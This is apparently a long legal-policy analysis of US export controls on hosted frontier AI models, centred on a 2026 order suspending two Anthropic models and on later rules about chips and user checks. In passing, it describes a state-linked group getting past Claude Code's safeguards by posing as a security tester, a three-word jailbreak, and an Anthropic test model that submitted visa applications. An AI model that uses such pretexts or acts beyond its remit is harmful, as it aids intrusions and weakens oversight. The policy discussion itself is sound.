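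The amount of material also matters. A thousand-token answer takes up about 4 kilobytes. The weights of Alder, the hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters, take up about 2 terabytes, or 500 million times as much. A distiller does not need a full copy of the weights but does need a great many answers, so distillation could at most make a large, coordinated set of queries count as a release. A license requirement for bulk customers would address that risk without affecting a programmer in Toronto who asks a few questions a day.

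The government could also try to apply the EAR's rule on passwords to API keys, which work much like passwords. Under § 734.19, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) added along with the new definitions, someone who gives out a password knowing that it will lead to an unlicensed release needs the same permission as for the technology itself. But the rule covers information that lets someone read encrypted technology or software in unencrypted form, and an API key never lets the customer read the weights.

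### Whether the cited powers cover everyone

Lutnick relied partly on the U.S. Code's *§ 4817*, which requires the Commerce Secretary to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, including a notice to one company that it needs a license, so the form of the June letter was lawful. But the section applies only to technology that the government has identified through a process that involves several agencies and public comment. Anthropic had released the models three days before the letter, which left no time for public comment, so Commerce would have to show that it had already identified a wider class of technology that included them.

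Two other parts of § 4817 make the order harder to defend. When the Secretary decides how strict a control should be, he must consider which countries already face restrictions and who would use the technology for what, but the June order treated Canada and Russia alike. The section also forbids controls on "informational materials", a category in sanctions law that protects the free flow of information. Harvard Law Review says the EAR lack this limit, but it does apply to controls under § 4817. A customer that sued over the order argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, but no court decided the point.

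The other power comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. It is a firmer basis because it requires no earlier identification. It lets BIS demand a license for "specific exports" that might reach military-intelligence users, such as Russia's GRU, from Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and the countries under the strictest US restrictions, including Iran and North Korea.

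The risk was real, since any military intelligence service would want to use the model to find and exploit software flaws. Mayer Brown doubts much of the order's legal basis but accepts that BIS had factual grounds in the public record to worry about these users.

The government can also argue that a license requirement for Russia alone might fail because a GRU officer could open an account as a Canadian programmer. § 744.22 applies to such users "wherever located", but if Anthropic cannot tell a real Canadian from a false one, only a wider control would stop the officer. However, the officer could also pose as an American, and the order let American users continue. Requiring user verification would have addressed the danger more directly.

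The rule's other provisions also suit a short list of hostile agencies better than the whole world. Officials review applications under § 744.22 with a presumption of denial, and the only license exception covers certain government uses. Read literally, the rule would have subjected a Canadian software company to the same presumption as the GRU. Mayer Brown knows of no earlier case in which BIS used these grounds to require a license for every foreign person.

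The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a narrower tool that does not depend on calling access an export. Its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) extended its rules to certain activities of US persons connected with military-intelligence users. BIS could tell an American developer to stop serving a suspected GRU account even if the service exports nothing. That power would give BIS no reason to cut off ordinary foreigners.

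The lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds the government's case persuasive. She argues that export control has always covered intangible technology, and that the cautious course is to stop a deemed export first and settle the technical dispute later. Her argument is a good defense of acting quickly on uncertain evidence, but it does not answer the legal objection, because it assumes that letting a foreigner use the model is a deemed export.

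### When an answer is the export

Rozenshtein offers a theory that avoids much of this difficulty by treating the model's answer, rather than the model, as the export. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop or use other controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. An answer that explains how to build such a tool might therefore be controlled technology. This theory is compatible with the 2014 cloud opinion, under which technology may cross the border even when software does not.

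The theory works best when a model produces unpublished information, such as how to exploit a previously unknown router flaw that it found. If the model repeats a known technique from a public website, that information is already published and therefore outside the EAR.

Harvard Law Review objects that the June letter listed two models but no particular answers, nor the controlled items that those answers would help to develop. And an answer that the model has not yet written is at most potential access to technology, which BIS has said is not a release. Rozenshtein himself thinks the government could justify a blanket ban only as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards could.

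If the theory were correct, a provider would have to decide for each answer whether it was controlled technology and who was receiving it. Classifiers like those in Fable 5 could help with some of this, but they are built to detect dangerous content rather than items on a control list. The license exception for hacking tools would exempt many of these answers from the license requirement.

The differences between these theories are easiest to see in four cases. In the first, a French engineer without a green card works with the weights at Anthropic's California office. In the second, a user in Lisbon asks Fable 5 for a bread recipe. In the third, the same user asks it for instructions to exploit a new flaw in a router. In the fourth, an American in Ohio asks for the same instructions.

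| Person and request | June 2026 order | BIS's cloud opinions | Theory that some answers are controlled technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| French engineer handling weights | License needed | Not covered; probably a deemed export | Not needed, because the weights are already technology |
| User in Lisbon, bread recipe | License needed | No export | No controlled technology |
| User in Lisbon, exploit instructions | License needed | No export of software; possibly an export of technology | Export, but an exception may remove the license requirement |
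| American in Ohio, exploit instructions | No license needed | No export | No export unless she sends them abroad or shares them with a foreign person |

The government's case is strongest for the engineer, since she can inspect and copy the model itself. The 2011 opinion on network administrators would probably not protect Anthropic. LexisNexis' *Exporting data to a cloud could mean importing trouble* (2013) reports that BIS specifically left open what happens when a cloud provider releases controlled technology to other foreign employees. Export Law Blog criticized even that narrow opinion, arguing that someone who gives a foreigner access to controlled technology is a deemed exporter whether or not he is an exporter in the usual sense.

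Anthropic's best defense would be that weights are more like object code than technology, because people cannot read them. BIS took the opposite view in the Diffusion Rule, though the rule exempted deemed exports. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights could also keep foreign researchers from fixing the problem that worried officials.

In the other three cases, the order separated people by nationality regardless of what they asked, so the bread recipe needed a license and the American's exploit did not. Controlling answers would at least separate the recipe from the exploit. It still would not cover the American's instructions, though they are as dangerous as those sent to Lisbon. Export law controls what foreigners receive, so a government worried about what anyone might do with a model also needs another law.

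### A lawsuit without a ruling

According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the lack of interagency review by saying that the State, Defense and Energy Departments review license applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters. His defense fits § 744.22, which gives BIS alone the power to issue them. It fits less clearly with § 4817, under which Commerce sets the level of control in coordination with other departments "as appropriate". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies.

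Four House members, two from each party, had already sent Lutnick 12 questions on June 18 and asked for answers by June 26. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the public process in § 4817 and what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and who would decide when to restore access.

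A court could have settled some of the legal questions. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, depends on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it sued the government in federal court in Washington and asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing partly that it exceeded the government's legal powers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could not regain ground lost to competitors during the shutdown.

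Legion dropped the suit after access returned, so no judge ruled on whether a query is an export. One of its lawyers said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat. The government did not give up its theory either, as Lutnick never conceded that the models had not needed an export license before. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he attributed the withdrawal of the restrictions to a new evaluation of "diversion risks" and wrote that exports of the models, "including deemed export", no longer needed a license.

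The lack of a ruling probably favors BIS. Another letter could take effect within hours, while a customer needs days or weeks to get a court order. If BIS withdraws the letter before a judge decides, as it did here, the customer loses its reason to continue the lawsuit, and the next company has no precedent to cite.

### What new rules could settle

The Remote Access Security Act would address the order's weakest point by amending the 2018 statute to let BIS regulate a foreign person's remote access to items subject to the EAR. The government would then no longer have to argue that a query releases the model. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it was still pending in Congress on June 30.

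Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power now, since the House would have had little reason to pass it if existing law were enough. The inference is reasonable, but it isn't conclusive because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

Even if the bill became law, BIS would have to decide which models to control and for whom. It could start with 0Y521, the holding category for new items. Mayer Brown suggests using it to tell all developers what the government is worried about. The Y stands for the type of item, so a model would be 0D521 as software or 0E521 as technology. This classification would matter to the French engineer because the deemed-export rule covers technology but not object code.

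A published entry would apply to every developer whose model met its description. OpenAI or Google could check a planned model against the entry before release, which they could not do with a letter addressed to Anthropic. But unless Congress also passed the bill on remote access, customers using a listed model on an American server through an API would still not be receiving an export under the 2014 opinion.

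## Review before release and checks on users after June 2026

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show their strongest models to the government before release. The order states that it creates no license requirement. Since then officials have set up a task force on AI, asked a second developer to delay a public launch, and said openly that they can use export controls on companies that do not cooperate. In November BIS restricted who may rent large numbers of advanced chips in data centers abroad.

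None of these measures makes a model provider check every user's nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June.

### Executive Order 14409

The order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) is mostly about cybersecurity. It tells agencies to better protect their own computer systems and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for cyber defense. It also tells the Treasury to lead the setup of a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

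Section 3 gave officials until August 1 to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a threshold score. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are above the threshold and therefore "covered frontier models". By the same date officials had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

- ask whether a model it is still developing counts as covered
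- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- choose, together with the government, the trusted partners who get early access

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer plans to give its partners a model on September 1, government testers could have it from August 2. The order doesn't limit how long the developer can then wait before releasing the model to the public, so the public release might come a week later or the next spring.

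A test of ability can catch a small, efficient model that a count of training operations would miss, but a developer has to ask the NSA for the result. The test also covers only hacking, so it would miss a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen.

Under its closing provision, nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, concluded that the government had no veto and that developers kept control of their release dates. Just Security, a law and policy website, argued that the President could not have required licenses without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked such a requirement.

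However, another clause preserves all the powers agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department claimed to be using such powers on June 12, so its letter did not contradict the text of the order. The courts were also slower than Just Security expected, since Legion LegalTech got its access back before any judge ruled.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that the order treats advanced models as potential dual-use tools, like sensors and lasers, that officials should see early. Unlike a laser exporter, a developer can opt out, and the research service warns that one might. It also warns that the threshold might miss dangerous models, that 30 days might be too short to find the risks, and that storing sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would give hackers an attractive target.

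### An unpublished framework and a delayed launch

As of July, the government had still not published the framework's procedures, standards or definitions, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In October, Adam Conner, who wrote that article and leads the center's technology policy work, asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

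On June 26, while Claude Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The company said it was doing this at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, reports that OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default" but considered it the best way to work with the administration toward wider access. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

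Those 12 days fell between the release to partners and the release to the public, and the executive order sets no limit on that period.

Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. He argues that no single step amounts to a license, but the government now sets the standard for a model and decides who gets it early and when the public may have it. The June order showed developers what could happen if they refused. He also worries that a secret process could let an administration give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other.

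OpenAI did change its launch because officials asked, so Conner is right that the framework is less voluntary in practice than on paper. But two cases are weak evidence of a settled system. Both models were available to the public within three weeks of the government's intervention, and OpenAI may have wanted good relations with officials for other reasons, such as its defense contract. If a developer launched a covered model against the government's wishes and the government did nothing, that would be stronger evidence about whether the framework is voluntary.

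A formal licensing law could protect developers better than the present arrangement by setting clear criteria, a deadline and a route to court, the three protections suggested by Bernstein's encryption case. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained to Politico of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as quoted by PYMNTS. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Such a law would make the government's power more explicit but also easier to challenge.

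Foreign governments have a different complaint. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, points out that the US government gets exclusive early access to these models and keeps the threshold for that access classified.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Since Executive Order 14434 of 2026, US government documents have called AI "super intelligence" (SI). In September the chief executives of six leading developers signed an Accord on Super Intelligence with the White House. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which is a weaker commitment than a contract or a regulation.

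The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has to put the accord into practice. Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

The Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter on October 15 that gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. They did commission a report on AI risks from the President's science advisers and warn companies not to delay reporting incidents. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

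Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the Force, is building the system that developers will use to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) describes an interview in which he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line. He said Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model, but Anthropic disputes that it refused.

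Michael cited the old limits on encryption exports as a precedent. The Clinton administration did use export permission to get something else it wanted through its key-recovery terms, but those terms were in a published regulation and applied to every company.

His statement could also hurt the government in court. One of the powers behind the June letter, § 744.22, depends on a risk that exports will reach foreign military-intelligence users. A developer's failure to report an incident promptly does not create that risk. If BIS restricted a model after a dispute about reporting, the developer could quote Michael to argue that the stated reason was a pretext. Its customers would still lose access to the model while the case was pending.

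### Four different checks on a user

A provider that wants to keep serving some people during a restriction has to know who they are. "User verification" can mean any of four checks, and passing one is little evidence that a user would pass the others.

| Check | Evidence the provider needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A person's identity | An identity document and a live photo, or a login that an employer vouches for | Citizenship, if the document is a driver's license; what the person intends to do |
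| An organization's purpose | A description of the work, proof that the organization does such work, and later monitoring | Whether every employee keeps to that purpose |
| A person's nationality | A passport and, for a foreign citizen, any green card or proof of protected status | Who employs or directs the person |
| A company's ultimate parent | Company registers and ownership records, followed up to the top | Which people use the account |

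Vendors that run access programs for security workers mainly check who the users are and what they plan to do. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, lets individuals verify their identity and lets companies request access for a team. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program takes applications from professionals whose work, such as penetration testing, would otherwise trigger Claude's safeguards.

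Checks like these are a sensible defense against misuse, because a criminal has to invent a credible employer as well as a name. They would be of little use in obeying the June order, which depends on whether a user is a foreign person, regardless of purpose. An honest Brazilian penetration tester could pass the checks and still be a foreign person. The checks also would not have settled the dispute over the South Korean company in Glasswing, which was about the company's suspected ties to China.

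All four checks become harder when the user reaches the model through another firm's product. For example, a bookkeeper in Ohio might use an accounting program that her employer bought from a reseller. When she asks the program's built-in AI assistant a question, the software company sends it to the model's developer. The company uses its own API key for her question and those of thousands of other people.

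- **Identity:** The developer sees the accounting company's key and perhaps a user number. Only her employer has seen her documents.
- **Purpose:** The accounting company has an honest purpose, but one of its users may not. The developer sees the requests without knowing much about who sent them.
- **Nationality:** Her employer checked that she may work in the United States. The accounting company knows at most a billing address, which belongs to the employer.
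- **Ultimate parent:** The reseller may know who owns the employer, but has no reason to tell the developer.

The necessary facts often exist, but no single company holds them all. Software makers that sold encryption through resellers had a similar problem in the 1990s. Today the developer could require its business customers by contract to check their users and attach a user number to each request, but it would then depend on how carefully those customers did so.

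Checking who owns a customer takes a lot of work, even when the customer is a direct one. BIS's Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions on certain blacklisted companies to any foreign company in which they own at least 50 percent. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) notes that liability is strict, so a seller can break the rule without knowing it. Holdings are added together, so the restrictions apply if one blacklisted company owns 30 percent of a customer and another owns 25 percent.

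According to the law firm Parker Poe (2026), the rule would make cloud and software-service companies trace owners even for the most routine items, and no screening tool on the market can add up holdings across blacklists. European privacy law and a Chinese law against foreign sanctions may also forbid customers from handing over the information. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025 after trade talks with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended through January 10, 2027.

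### The November rule on rented chips

BIS's rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on November 19, 2026. Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips had been renting them abroad. BIS (2026) said the rule should stop them from getting around existing restrictions this way. It also said, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

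The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by avoiding the facts.

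Computing power is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to the total across linked data centers, which share work and data as one system. If subsidiaries of Chinese companies rent 400 H100s at one site and 400 at a linked site, the operator exceeds the threshold even though neither site does so alone.

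To stay within the rule, a data center has to find out several things about its customers and keep the answers current:

- where each customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters
- whether a customer is buying computing power for another company, since the rule covers services "to or for" the companies concerned
- how much computing power these companies use in total, including at linked sites
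- whether a change of customer, owner or use has brought the data center over the threshold
- whether an exception applies, such as the one for recommendation systems in online shops and social media

An operator that already served such companies above the threshold has until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If it keeps serving them without one, it may face restrictions on future supplies. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, had already required buyers to screen their customers rigorously to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

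The November rule also requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be passed on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the US are exempt if monthly reports are filed.

The November rule has a much safer legal basis than the June letter. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, finds that the rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing without fully reversing them. BIS attached the license to the supply of the chips, which is an export in the ordinary sense, and made the use of the chips a condition, so it did not have to argue that a customer who logs in receives an export.

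The November rule and the June letter also differ in whom they restrict. Under the rule, a French bank may rent unlimited chips even if a Chinese citizen on its staff operates them, while the Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company counts as Chinese. The June letter would have stopped the bank, the subsidiary and the employee. The rule's headquarters test is easier to apply, because providers have far fewer corporate customers than users, and it more closely matches the government's stated concern about particular countries.

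### A firm with 40 staff and 10,000 users

A hypothetical American company sells contract-review software built on a hosted frontier model. It has 40 staff, including six foreign nationals, and 10,000 end users at 250 business customers. The government orders the model's developer to get a license before any foreign person uses the model. The developer says it will keep serving only customers who can separate foreign persons from their other users.

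The company can check its staff in an afternoon if it has the right records. Suppose two of the six hold green cards and one is a refugee with protected status. Under the EAR's definition, only the other three are foreign persons. The company therefore needs to know immigration status as well as citizenship. It should ask all 40 people the same question and keep the answers out of hiring decisions, because US law limits discrimination by citizenship.

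End users are much harder to check. Suppose 8,500 connect from the United States and 1,500 from abroad. Blocking foreign internet addresses would cut off the 1,500, including any Americans who are traveling. If 4 percent of the users in the United States are foreign persons, those 340 people would still have access. Users abroad could also get around the block with a service that disguises their location.

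Checking documents would be more accurate but slow. At one minute per user, 10,000 checks would take about 167 hours, or four weeks of one person's work. Asking the 250 customers which of their employees are foreign persons would be quicker, since employers already hold much of this information. The company would then depend on the customers' answers, and should suspend any user whose employer has not replied.

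| | Know | Log | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Whether each person is a foreign person | Who used which API key or test tool, and when | The three foreign persons, including through shared keys and administrator accounts |
| Business customers | The country under whose law each is organized | Who confirmed this, when and from what evidence | Every account of a company organized abroad |
| End users | Whether each is a foreign person | A user number, the time and the model for every request | Foreign persons, and anyone whose status is unknown |
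| Automated tasks | The person for whom each task runs | The same user number | Tasks started by or for a blocked user, including scheduled ones |

The software must apply the block on the company's servers each time it chooses a model, because hiding a button would not stop a scheduled task or a request sent directly to the server. The company also has to keep its evidence, because the EAR require exporters to keep records for five years. Where the rules allow it, recording the result and date of a check is safer than storing passport scans.

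This order would not require the company to trace its customers' parent companies, since a firm organized in the United States is not a foreign person merely because foreigners own it. An order modeled on the November rule would require this tracing and would make the staff's citizenship irrelevant. A company that can't predict which kind of order will come should at least record where each customer is organized and who owns it, which takes 250 checks.

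None of these records would have kept the service running on June 12, because Anthropic closed the models to everyone. They might have helped two weeks later, when the government let listed organizations and their foreign employees use the models again.

### Rules in force, announcements and forecasts

By early December 2026, only some of this tightening was binding.

| Status | Measure | Next date |
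|---|---|---|
| In force | The November rule on advanced chips | Comments close January 19, 2027; existing data centers need licenses by February 17 |
| In force | BIS's power to send is-informed letters, though no court has ruled on its use for hosted models | None |
| In force, but voluntary for developers | The framework under Executive Order 14409 | None; the text is unpublished |
| Adopted but suspended | The Affiliates Rule | The suspension ends January 10, 2027 |
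| Announced | The Super Intelligence Force's incident reporting system and its report on AI risks | The Force's 120 days end February 12, 2027 |
| Proposed in Congress | The Remote Access Security Act, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act | None |
| Forecast | Terms of the voluntary framework in government purchasing rules and private contracts | None |

WilmerHale expects the framework's terms to spread first in regulated industries and among companies that sell to the government. This is plausible because a federal agency can demand a security review from its suppliers without a new law, and the suppliers can demand the same from the developers they depend on.

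The voluntary framework may affect companies that build on other firms' models sooner than that. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* advises them to check whether their contracts cover government access before release, and to watch how officials and developers choose trusted partners. A company outside that group could get a new model weeks after a competitor inside it.

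## Munition, dual-use item or neither: the options compared

The US government has five main ways to restrict a frontier model:

1. Put the model on the Munitions List.
2. Put the model or its weights on the Commerce Control List as a dual-use item.
3. Control particular dangerous abilities or answers.
4. Pass a domestic safety law that covers every user.
5. Control the chips and computing power that models need.

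The case for the Munitions List is the weakest. A dual-use listing makes sense for weights, while a domestic law is better suited to API access because it can treat American and foreign attackers alike.

### The four premises of the munitions case

Officials described Fable 5 in the language of weapons but acted under dual-use law. David Sacks, the President's technology adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", as Rozenshtein quotes him. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Sacks also held Anthropic to its own words, saying the company had called Mythos a cyber weapon that needed regulation. A full argument for treating such a model as a munition needs four premises:

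1. Some models give their users a decisive ability to attack.
2. An ability of that kind belongs on the Munitions List.
3. A license system can contain it.
4. The benefit is greater than the cost to defenders and to commerce.

There is good evidence for the first premise. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about 30 companies and government bodies. By Anthropic's estimate, which Cody cites, the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The institute estimated the attack would take an expert 20 hours. At that success rate, an attacker would have a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. An earlier Mythos model completed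 the same attack more often.

The legal test for a new munition is whether it provides a "critical military or intelligence advantage", which depends on what everyone else has. EFF considers Mythos at most a modest improvement on existing technology and says other developers are already closing the gap. A model might therefore pass the test when it is released and fail it a year later. Classification could take longer than that, since the State Department took two years to classify a handful of gun files.

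The second premise conflicts with how the government has treated hacking tools. It classed even control systems for spyware as dual-use items, although they are designed for breaking into devices. If Fable 5 were a munition, it would be under stricter law than a product built only for intrusion, even though it also drafts contracts and balances accounts.

A supporter of the munitions option could answer that the munitions entries for thermal cameras apply to any buyer once a camera performs well enough. The State Department could legally write a similar entry for models, based on a score on a hacking test, but the entry would cover everything a model does because of its hacking ability.

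Specialized military AI, such as a model that helps a missile choose its target, is much closer to the usual meaning of a munition than a chatbot that can also write exploits. According to JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, training data may already count as munitions data if they reflect the performance of listed weapons or contain targeting parameters.

Officials' conduct also counts against the second premise. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Patching the safeguards doesn't make the underlying model less capable, so if its capability had made it a munition, it would still have been one when access returned.

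### Whether a license can contain a model, and at what cost

Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods. This is partly because officers can inspect a shipment of chips at the border but, as CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible Goods* points out, cannot do the same with a file.

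The history mostly supports Sherman if export controls are meant to keep something out of foreigners' hands altogether, since both PGP and the Liberator files spread abroad. Controls have a better record at causing delay, and those on encryption gave American intelligence several useful years. Sherman's thesis also applies better to weights than to API access.

Control of a hosted model has a different weakness, because it depends on the provider knowing who is asking. The group that used Claude Code got past its safeguards by posing as a security company doing authorized tests, and people willing to do that would presumably lie on a sign-up form too. The third premise is therefore doubtful for the foreign spies the control is meant to stop, though it is true of honest foreigners, who would stop when told to.

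The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. In her blog post on the Amazon report, the security expert Katie Moussouris described a three-word jailbreak, "Fix this code", according to Fortune (2026). She argues that Fable's value to defenders outweighs the risk that attackers will use the technique. Before the shutdown, Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software.

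Munitions control would also hinder safety testing. Lawfare notes that under the ITAR even an informal conversation with a foreign colleague about how a model could help weaponize anthrax may need approval. The UK institute that made progress on jailbreaking Fable 5 within days is part of a foreign government. If Fable 5 were a munition, Anthropic would need permission or an exemption before letting the institute test it.

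The commercial costs are real but easy to exaggerate. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, concede that a model like Mythos could give a hostile state real advantages if its safeguards failed. They still think denying it to foreigners will backfire, because customers who have seen access disappear overnight will look for alternatives. The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised access without borders. The Japanese company Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

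Z.ai could not have trained a model overnight, so the order could have influenced only the timing and the advertising. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report growth in the use of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Their share rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the service's top models in 2026. Most of that period came before the order, and these models are also cheap. The figures show that foreign customers have alternatives, but not how many left because of the shutdown.

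They also overstate how many staff a ban on foreign nationals would shut out. They write that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that the ban would exclude most of the engineers. But many people born abroad have become citizens or hold green cards, and the export rules don't count either group as foreign persons. The ban would still affect enough staff to hurt a research company.

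### Listing the model as a dual-use item

Dual-use law is more flexible. The Commerce Department can require a license for exports to Russia but not to Canada, exempt hospitals, or drop a control when better products become available. Cremean (2026), in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that regulators should keep using the 2018 dual-use statute for AI but write the controls narrowly and weigh their costs. Loveless, the export lawyer who defended the June order, calls a frontier model "exactly the kind of dual-use capability the regime exists to govern".

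Harvard Law Review suggests that Commerce could have given the models an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) instead of relying on its theory that access to a model counts as a release. A published entry would have addressed part of EFF's complaint about the June controls. EFF objected that similar models remained uncontrolled and that officials acted without clear and fair standards.

The main objection is that export law, as Tech Policy Press describes it, is built around discrete transfers, whereas anyone with an account can use a hosted model at any time. Supporters can reply that Congress could change this through the Remote Access Security Act. But providers would then have to know their customers much as banks do, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns about remote access to computing power.

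A listing limited to unpublished weights avoids most of these problems. It covers a copy sent to a foreign data center, a sale to a foreign company and theft by a foreign agent, without affecting the accountant with a subscription. The free-speech objection is also weaker, since the developer is not trying to publish anything. Developers already keep these weights secret, so the listing would put little burden on them and add only a little protection. It would mainly give the government a say when a developer wants to install a model abroad.

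### Controlling answers instead of models

A third approach controls what a model produces rather than the model itself. The Law Reform Institute tested publicly available models from four leading American developers with help from an expert on munitions classification. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, every model produced information that would probably count as munitions data in at least one category. The testers asked plain questions and used no jailbreaks. They did not build anything from the answers, so the test does not establish that the information was correct.

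The argument for this approach is that a missile drawing is equally dangerous whether an engineer or a model produced it, and export law already defines technical data by content. If the model's answer is the export, the company that runs the model is the most likely exporter. Civil liability is strict, so the company could be responsible even if a user tricked the model into answering.

Classification is the obstacle, because experts can need hours to decide whether a piece of information is controlled, and the decision also depends on the recipient's nationality and on whether someone has already published the information. If a provider's models wrote a million technical answers a day and an expert needed two hours for each, the provider would need 250,000 experts working eight-hour days. If a filter sent only one answer in 10,000 to experts, 25 of them could do the work, but no expert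 would review the controlled answers that the filter missed.

Just Security accepts that perfect compliance is impossible and proposes concentrating on the most sensitive fields. It also wants officials to consider whether foreign models give the same answers. The proposal is sensible, and close to what Anthropic's classifiers already do for hacking and biology. A provider that blocks a dangerous answer for everyone does not have to find out who asked, but then the nationality rules that make this export control have no effect.

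### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to a set of findings while leaving their models available. The findings were weaknesses they had discovered in cryptography and reported to the US government. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

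*NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (Digg, December 2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement did not announce a pause. The agency once made a similar voluntary arrangement with academic cryptographers.

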